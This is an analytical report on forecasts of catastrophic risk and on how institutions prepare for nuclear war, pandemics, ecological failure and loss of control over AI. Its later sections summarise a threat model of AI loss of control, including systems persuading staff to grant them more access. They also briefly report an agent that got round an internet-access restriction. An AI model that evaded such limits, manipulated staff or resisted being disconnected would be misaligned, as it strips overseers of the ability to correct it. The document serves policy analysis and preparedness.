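The research group AI Impacts ran large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part, about 15 per cent of those the group contacted. The survey covered only AI, so it can't be used to rank AI against other dangers.

The wording of a survey question can affect estimates of AI risk. Some respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could lead to that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Naming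 a mechanism apparently made the disaster easier to imagine.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculative dangers distract people from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That complaint may justify spending less time on such surveys, but it doesn't show that the estimates are wrong.

### The missing question about civil order

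Hardly any survey asks how likely civil order is to break down, and a threshold based on deaths also leaves out permanent disempowerment.

The 2026 panel came closer with a question about democracy. Eight of the ten largest economies are democracies, and the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of them would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This forecast concerns self-government rather than civil order. The panel also gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Panellists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error in critical infrastructure. Such an event could disrupt essential services, but the panel wasn't asked whether a government could restore them.

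In a survey reported in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that under current trends, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results within five years. The University of Queensland (2026) explains that a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so a wave of fraud could pass the financial threshold without threatening any government. Respondents who expected only such fraud could therefore have given the same answer as those who expected the end of democracy.

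If the 18 risks were independent, there would be at least an 85 per cent chance of one or more catastrophes within five years. The panel's experts gave at most a one in four chance of a much smaller disaster by 2031. The two results are compatible if a single event would count under many of the 18 headings. But people also tend to give higher total probabilities when asked about each part of a danger separately.

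### Who answers

Experts who agree to spend months discussing global catastrophe are unlikely to be typical of their profession. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. According to a copy of Williams's post, the organisers said the biology specialists were probably more worried about catastrophe than their field as a whole. The dropout rate was 51 per cent among the experts and 19 per cent among the superforecasters, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement.

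The organisers also surveyed the public, whose answers varied enormously with the wording of the question. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very rare events. An employee of the institute thought the wording affected the tournament's participants less, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody ran the same experiment on the participants.

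### Whether anyone has the necessary knowledge

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. They say forecasters can justify a probability mainly by counting how often similar events have happened, as insurers do with car accidents, or by calculating from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. Extinction by AI has no close precedent and no such theory, so estimates of its probability rest on subjective judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor see no evidence that experts or superforecasters have any special skill at judging events of this kind.

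The objection also applies to the older dangers, but less strongly. For natural plagues, forecasters could start from the historical record. Most teams thought that a disease killing more than 1 per cent of humanity had appeared in about 0.3 per cent of years, which implies a chance of about 20 per cent by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3.6 per cent, mainly because they expected modern medicine to help. So even where the historical record was best, forecasters' judgement lowered the estimate by a factor of nearly six. For nuclear catastrophe, teams disagreed about whether to treat the relevant past frequency as zero or as one or two attacks in 77 years.

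Clancy replies that the tournament's forecasts are the best anyone can produce, and that critics should explain why people shouldn't start from them. He is right that decisions require some estimate. Even a government that spends nothing on a danger is making a judgement about it. But the best available forecasts could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and the two groups' estimates of extinction by engineered pathogens differ by that much.

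Narayanan co-authored the paper that launched the institute's panel. This is not a contradiction, because researchers can check the answers to many of the panel's questions, which concern AI progress over the next few years.

### What the forecasters got wrong

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 per cent probability, and AI experts 24.6 per cent, to the progress that occurred on four benchmarks. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 per cent likely.

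People who fear AI use this record to argue that the low estimates of risk are out of date. They have a point, since forecasters who expect weak AI will expect it to do little harm. But the tournament's follow-up survey suggests that expecting more powerful AI would raise the low estimates only so far. Superforecasters who answered it had put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 0.225 per cent, and they raised this to 1 per cent when asked to assume that AGI arrived by 2070. The AI experts went from 2 per cent to 6. Both groups raised their estimates but remained far apart, so much of their disagreement must concern what such systems would do and whether people could stop them.

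The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of risk by 2100. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and individual forecasters generally did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Forecasters overestimated progress in clean technology, expecting green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was, so their underestimate of AI progress did not reflect a general pessimism about technology.

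### Failed predictions of doom

Sceptics can point to a long record of failed predictions of catastrophe. Paul Ehrlich, who lost the bet on metal prices, wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed a few million. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said that if the nuclear arms race continued, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. World population also fell below von Foerster's curve long before its doomsday date. Reassuring predictions have also failed. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful power from atoms as "moonshine", nine years before the first nuclear reactor worked.

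These failed predictions are good evidence against confident dates and against any method that keeps producing them. They are much weaker evidence against a forecast of a few per cent, which implies that the disaster probably won't happen. The record is also biased on extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. That bias doesn't apply to predictions of famine or war, which leave many survivors.

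If no AI catastrophe occurs by 2100, that will be only weak evidence about which forecasts were right. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12 per cent chance of such a catastrophe, and its superforecasters gave 2.1 per cent. The experts therefore gave an 88 per cent chance of avoiding one, and the superforecasters 97.9 per cent. Suppose an observer initially thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right. If there is no catastrophe, the observer should put the odds at about 53 to 47 in favour of the superforecasters. A catastrophe would shift the odds to about 85 to 15 in favour of the experts, but the observer would learn this too late to prevent it.

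Nuclear history is equally weak evidence. Some forecasters used the "rule of three", by which an event that has not happened in n years could still have a yearly chance of up to about 3/n. By this rule, 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe are consistent with a yearly chance anywhere from nearly zero to almost 4 per cent, and the upper limit would make a catastrophe about 95 per cent likely by 2100.

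Forecasters tried to get more data from the record by counting near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis and false alarms. But they then have to guess how close each one came to war, and some near misses may still be secret. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the same difficulty in forecasting tournaments generally, where feedback is slow and it is hard to find short-term events that reliably indicate the long-term danger.

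## What each scenario requires of institutions

Governments have to prepare for catastrophes whose probability nobody knows. Their treaties, stockpiles, emergency plans and abandoned promises are evidence of how well institutions might cope. This record is long for war, disease and hunger but very short for AI.

| Scenario | What to prevent | Who has to act | Time available | What has to survive |
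|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | A deliberate or mistaken launch | A few leaders and their armed forces | Years to agree limits, about half an hour after a long-range launch | A lawful chain of command, food, fuel |
| Severe pandemic | Uncontrolled spread, and empty control rooms | Doctors, health ministries, utilities | Days to report, perhaps six weeks to protect workers | Power, water and food supplies |
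| Ecological failure | Damage beyond repair, and export bans in bad years | All large economies | Decades to limit the damage, months once harvests fail | Farmland, seeds, trade |
| Singularity | AI that nobody can correct, or that a small group controls | A few companies, and governments able to inspect them | Unknown, and mostly before the event | The power to switch systems off and to manage without them |

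Officials who survive a war or a plague can ration food, reopen courts and correct their mistakes, but after a loss of control over AI they might have no authority left, or might depend on the system they wanted to stop. Institutions therefore have to do most of the work before control is lost, when nobody can say how urgent it is. The assessment by Willis and colleagues lists ways to improve response and recovery for the five other hazards it covers, but calls them "not applicable" for AI because the possible pathways and outcomes are so uncertain.

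### Nuclear limits and hotlines

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits. For almost six years, the limits were legally binding but neither country inspected the other's bases.

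Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump ignored the offer and said he wanted China in any new treaty, and the Kremlin doubted that an informal extension was possible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

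On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the leaders' joint statement contained no steps towards limits. It repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. Russia had affirmed it in January 2022, shortly before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

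China has more than 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China has long said it would accept limits only after the other two made deep cuts. According to Trump, China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. He said a country needs only "about ten", but that cuts on that scale were hard for him.

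Even within New START's limits, the United States and Russia together could have fired 3,100 warheads. Scaling from the largest war in the soot simulations, that would have produced about 106 million tonnes of soot, enough to cause a worldwide famine. The limits would not have made such a war much less terrible. Their main benefit was that each side knew roughly what the other had, which gave it less reason to build more warheads out of fear. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but it is hard to say how much the treaties contributed, because the end of the Cold War gave both sides other reasons to scrap weapons.

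Hotlines let governments communicate quickly in the last hours before a war. During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's messages. The two governments set up a direct teletype link the next year and used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain to each other what their forces were doing.

A crisis link is useful only if somebody answers. In 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Washington and Moscow held no high-level military talks from 2021 until the day New START expired, when they agreed to resume them. In Shenzhen, Xi proposed a crisis channel for all three powers, but it was still only a proposal at the end of 2026.

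### Keeping a lawful government

If a war kills a country's leaders, somebody has to be able to give orders that soldiers and officials will accept as lawful. Continuity-of-government plans name successors and give them protected places to work. In the United States, one member of the cabinet stays away whenever the president addresses Congress, so that a single attack cannot kill everyone in the line of succession.

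The American plans protect the presidency better than they protect Congress. The Constitution requires elections to fill empty seats in the House of Representatives. A 2005 law gives states 49 days to hold them once more than 100 seats are vacant, which would be nearly impossible in a state without power or post. A president might therefore govern for months without a working legislature. The plans can also fail in simple ways. On 11 September 2001, one of the few times American officials have used them, President Bush had trouble reaching Washington by telephone from his aircraft.

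Records have to survive as well, because a government that has lost its registers of citizens, land and debts can't easily collect taxes or settle disputes. Estonia keeps copies of its most important state databases in Luxembourg, partly in case of invasion.

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which led to the assessment by Willis and colleagues. The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the federal emergency agency, FEMA, to assess the largest risks, plan how to supply civilians with basic needs such as food, water and communications, and test the plan in an exercise. It is one of the few laws that address planning for war, pandemic and AI together. But it requires a new assessment only every ten years, and AI systems changed a great deal in the two years after the first one.

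None of these plans would help much against a takeover by AI. They are designed for cases where a leader is missing and officials will obey whoever comes next in line. In a takeover, every minister could be alive and in office but unable to control the AI systems.

### What a pandemic leaves time for

If infections double every week, a government that reacts four weeks late faces 16 times as many. Vaccines come too late to help at this stage. Scientists in China published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December. Governments and drug companies have since set a target of 100 days, but the epidemic in the earlier example of a very lethal disease lasts only twelve weeks. Until a vaccine arrives, a country has to rely on early detection, isolation and protective equipment for its essential workers.

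Stockpiles of equipment tend to shrink after an emergency. The United States handed out about 85 million respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. The money to replace them would have had to come from budgets written between the two pandemics.

Countries already have a binding duty to report outbreaks. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of concluding that an event could become an international emergency. But the WHO can't punish a government that stays silent. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons is weaker still, because it created no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for nearly two decades.

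The WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it has no legal force yet. Countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and treatments that companies develop from them. A similar dispute arose in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford.

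Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their production in a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (Rebel News, 2026), an article hostile to the agreement, reports these figures and acknowledges that the text gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination.

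Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for finalising the PABS annex to the WHO's pandemic agreement. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) says they reported significant progress in November, at their ninth meeting, and planned three more. They now aim to finish by May 2027, as the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms. The United States, home to many of the largest vaccine makers, says its withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026. Even a finished agreement might therefore cover only part of the world's vaccine production.

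### Promises that have to last for decades

A government that protects a forest or cuts emissions can't easily stop its successors from reversing the decision. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The agreement obliges countries to submit plans but not to meet the targets in them.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has lasted much better. Countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. The protocol restricts trade with non-members and helps poorer members pay for substitutes. Few companies made the chemicals, and replacements soon became available, so the task was far easier than replacing fossil fuels.

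National law can also help a promise last. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires governments to set limits on emissions about twelve years ahead, on the advice of an independent committee. The Act had outlasted six changes of prime minister by 2024, though the Conservatives have since promised to repeal it.

Adaptation may be politically easier than prevention, because the benefits go to the country that pays. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Over the following decades, despite coups and changes of government, the country built shelters and a warning system staffed largely by volunteers. In 2020, the powerful Cyclone Amphan killed fewer than 50 people there.

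Food reserves can feed people for a time after a failed harvest. World cereal stocks equal roughly 30 per cent of a year's use. If production fell by 7 per cent, as crop yields do in the smallest simulated nuclear war, stocks could cover the gap for about four years. If production fell by 90 per cent, they would last about four months. Reserves are therefore good protection against ecological failure or a limited war, but after the largest wars they would give people only a little time to find other food. These figures assume that countries share their stocks, and China holds about half of them.

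Switzerland requires private companies to keep several months' supply of staples such as wheat, rice and sugar. A reserve can also lower prices before any of it is released. When exporting countries banned sales of rice abroad in 2008, the price roughly tripled within months. It began to fall after word spread that Japan might release rice from its stores.

### Preparing for a loss of control

The most detailed plan for the AI scenario comes from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They rank incidents by how much harm each does and how hard it is to contain. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.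 The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a deviation.

The plan's emergency scale leaves out human disempowerment because it is considered too uncertain. This keeps the plan practical, but an official who relied on the scale would not recognise gradual disempowerment as an emergency at any stage.

Nobody can yet reliably measure what an AI system might do given the chance, so Stix and colleagues concentrate on where it is used and what it can access. Suppose an electricity company wants AI to schedule repairs. Under their method, the company would first recognise that a power grid is a high-stakes setting and ask which other systems would fail if the grid did. It would then check whether the AI needs access to the switches, since sensor readings might be enough. If the AI does need the switches, the company could let it propose changes and have an engineer approve each one. The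 company should also expect that a more advanced system might persuade poorly informed staff to give it more access.

Each restriction costs money, and competitors may do without it. Stix and colleagues expect companies and armies to keep widening AI's access until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems could get enough resources and authority that the wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control. They think society is highly unlikely to avoid such a threat for ever, but they do not estimate its probability.

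Preparedness then means preventing a trigger from leading to disaster, year after year. This would make AI a state risk, like nuclear weapons.

Stix and colleagues also call for emergency response plans that cover a wide range of incidents and are easy to put into effect. A usable plan would have to settle in advance who may disconnect a system, how staff will communicate if the system can read or imitate their messages, and who will run the service without it. Somebody also has to notice the problem, which OpenAI was slow to do after the attack on Hugging Face.

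### Binding and voluntary rules for AI

The European Union has the strongest binding powers over AI. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from companies that make general-purpose AI models, test the models, fine the companies, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. According to Stix and colleagues, the code of practice under the Act lists loss of control among the risks that companies must assess. But the Commission can order a model's withdrawal only from the European market, which would not contain a system that had escaped from a laboratory elsewhere.

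California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attack on Hugging Face took about a week, so a report that met the 15-day deadline could have arrived after it was over. The law counts a loss of control as an incident only if somebody dies or is hurt, although it counts some kinds of deception by a model separately. Developers must describe how they use outside evaluators but don't have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

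The main federal measure is a voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor to check both, and have an independent board committee ensure that problems are fixed. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

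In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor has a reason not to upset a company that chooses and pays it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors, and the accord has no equivalent.

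Companies have also paused work on their own initiative. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. In September it paused training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got round a restriction on internet access. Anthropic promised that month to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes accept a delay, but the company decides when to resume. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

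| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Binding | European Commission |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Binding | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | State authorities |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nobody |
| Pauses and resident evaluators | Voluntary | The company itself |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed in September, still in preparation in November | Nobody |
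| International inspectorate | Proposal | Nobody |

A binding rule can be weaker than a voluntary one. New START was binding but had no inspections in its last years, whereas an outside evaluator working inside a laboratory may see a great deal without any legal power. A rule is most useful when it is binding, someone else can check compliance, and breaking it has consequences. The White House accord might provide the checking, but it is not binding and breaking it has no consequences.

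### Agreements between governments

The United States and China announced in September that they would hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is misleading because the US government now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The Chinese version of the announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), says "AI".

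In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China had begun the dialogue and were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models. A warning could help if an AI system were attacking computers in both countries and each suspected the other. But a government that had just lost control of a secret military system would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

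Bessent also said Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. A general could technically meet that requirement by approving each of the AI's recommendations within seconds. The agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same article, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that unless governments define which decisions must remain human, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

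Some people want an international body with the right to inspect AI projects. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI, but it can only publish assessments. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. The "Super Intelligence Force" he announced in October is an American body (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). US Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

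The nuclear precedent is mixed. Iraq accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency but still ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then sought wider rights of access. AI inspectors would also have fewer physical things to track. Uranium is hard to enrich secretly, and the nearest equivalent in AI is a large collection of advanced chips. But if AI of a given ability needs only a tenth as much computing power each year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 next year and 1,000 the year after. A fixed limit on chips would soon fail to prevent the projects it was designed to stop.

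### Measures that serve several purposes

A country that can run its infrastructure by hand is safer in all four scenarios. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches manually and restored power within about six hours. Staff could do the same if a war damaged the control network or an AI system stopped following their commands. They lose the skill if they don't practise it, and a company saves money every year by cutting that practice.

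Offline copies are useful for similar reasons. When malware destroyed the network of the shipping company Maersk in 2017, one intact copy of a vital directory survived in Ghana, only because a power cut happened to have disconnected the computer that held it. Maersk rebuilt its network from that copy.

People also need to know which messages to believe. In January 2018 an official in Hawaii mistakenly sent a warning of an incoming missile, and the authorities took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. Fabricated voices and videos will make it harder to tell which messages are real. A government could agree in advance with broadcasters and local officials on how they will confirm an announcement without the internet. This would help equally with evacuation, quarantine and rationing.

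Other measures help with one danger and increase another. A data centre with its own generators can keep hospitals' records available after an attack on the grid, but it is also harder to switch off. Closing borders slows a disease but may stop food shipments. Publishing a pathogen's genome lets laboratories start on a vaccine at once, and might also help someone copy it. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that its missiles could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Perimeter made a surprise attack less attractive, but it did so by reducing people's role in the decision to launch.

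### Emergency powers

A government might have only hours to stop a dangerous AI project, which is too little time for a court case or a new law. It would need powers it could use immediately, such as the right to seize computers or cut off their electricity. But a leader who wanted to take over the country with AI's help could use the same powers to do so.

Emergency powers have both saved and destroyed constitutional governments. In Germany, President Friedrich Ebert used them repeatedly in the early 1920s against uprisings and economic collapse, and the republic survived. In February 1933 his successor, Paul von Hindenburg, signed a decree suspending civil liberties after a fire in the parliament building. Adolf Hitler's government used the decree to arrest opponents, and it stayed in force until 1945.

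Time limits on emergency powers help only if somebody enforces them. National emergencies in the United States lapse after a year unless the president renews them, but for more than forty years presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

South Korea's check worked much faster. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which has the constitutional right to end it. Within about three hours, 190 of the Assembly's 300 members had entered the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn. Many of the soldiers had been slow or reluctant to carry out his orders. Davidson and colleagues expect this kind of resistance to disappear if machines replace soldiers.

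A government could make emergency powers safer by keeping them narrow. An order that only switches computers off gives a leader less power than one that hands them to the army. A leader could still abuse it by shutting down every laboratory except a loyal one, which would create a monopoly. An emergency law could therefore require officials to treat all projects above a certain size alike, let the legislature cancel the order, and have a separate body decide whether to restart the computers.

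### One controller or many

The case for central control is strongest if a single careless or malicious group could cause a catastrophe. Every additional laboratory that can build a dangerous system adds to the chance of an accident, and a company that pauses alone may fall behind. One authority could stop all the laboratories at the same time. Inspectors could also watch two or three large projects much more closely than fifty small ones.

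The case for dispersed power is that a central authority might itself be the danger. Anyone who captured it would control the most capable AI in the world, with no rival left to resist. Even an honest authority could be wrong, and its mistake would affect everybody. If several countries use different systems and rules, the others can learn from one country's failure.

Whether spreading control of AI makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on how many groups it takes to cause one. Suppose five groups each have a 10 per cent chance of misusing AI, independently of one another. If any one of them can cause a catastrophe alone, the chance of one is about 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if a single group had control. If a catastrophe requires all five to cooperate, the chance falls to 1 in 100,000. Spreading power therefore raises the risk from something like an engineered pathogen,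 which one group could release, but lowers the risk of a coup, which needs many people's help. Superintelligence could belong in either category, depending on whether one system could overpower the rest.

If five officials must all approve a project's shutdown and each is reachable 90 per cent of the time, the order will go out promptly only 59 per cent of the time. If any one of them can give the order, somebody will almost always be available. This suggests letting any one of several people stop a system but requiring several to agree before it restarts.

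Too many vetoes can cripple an institution. In the Polish–Lithuanian parliament, a single member could end the session and cancel all its decisions. Foreign powers bribed members to do so, and the state grew too weak to stop its neighbours from dividing it up. An AI company could likewise persuade or pay one official with a veto to keep halting its competitors.

Central control of the world's AI also raises the problem of who gives up power first. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, but planned to keep its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb.
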